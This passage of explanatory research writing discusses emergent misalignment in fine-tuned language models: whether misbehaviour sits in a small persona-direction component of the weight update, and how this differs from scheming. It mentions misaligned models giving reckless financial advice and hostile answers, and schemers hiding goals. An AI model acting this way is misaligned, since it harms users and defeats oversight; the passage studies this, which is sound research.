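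"Small" also has several meanings here. A rank-1 adapter is small compared with the matrix it changes, but it can contain thousands of numbers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead measures size by the magnitude of the weight changes. In three misaligned models, the part of the update along the persona directions made up only a few thousandths of the total. Deleting that part did not selectively remove the broad misbehaviour. In two of the models, the deletion reduced the narrow behaviour more than the broad misbehaviour, and in the third the two effects differed little. The model's disposition may therefore not reside in a small component, even one with a suggestive name.

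A model's behaviour can also change without its goal changing. For example, a model may score better on mathematics because it writes longer solutions. A model that gives reckless financial advice and hostile answers is not a schemer, since it misbehaves openly and shows no sign of hiding a goal until later.

Ordinary training won't necessarily find a small update just because one exists. Researchers obtained the rank-1 and 13-parameter updates by restricting training to changes that small, much as they obtained the smallest image classifiers by training within a random subspace. Full fine-tuning can reach every network that a low-rank adapter can, but in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment with flawed code, it reached a different solution from the low-rank one.
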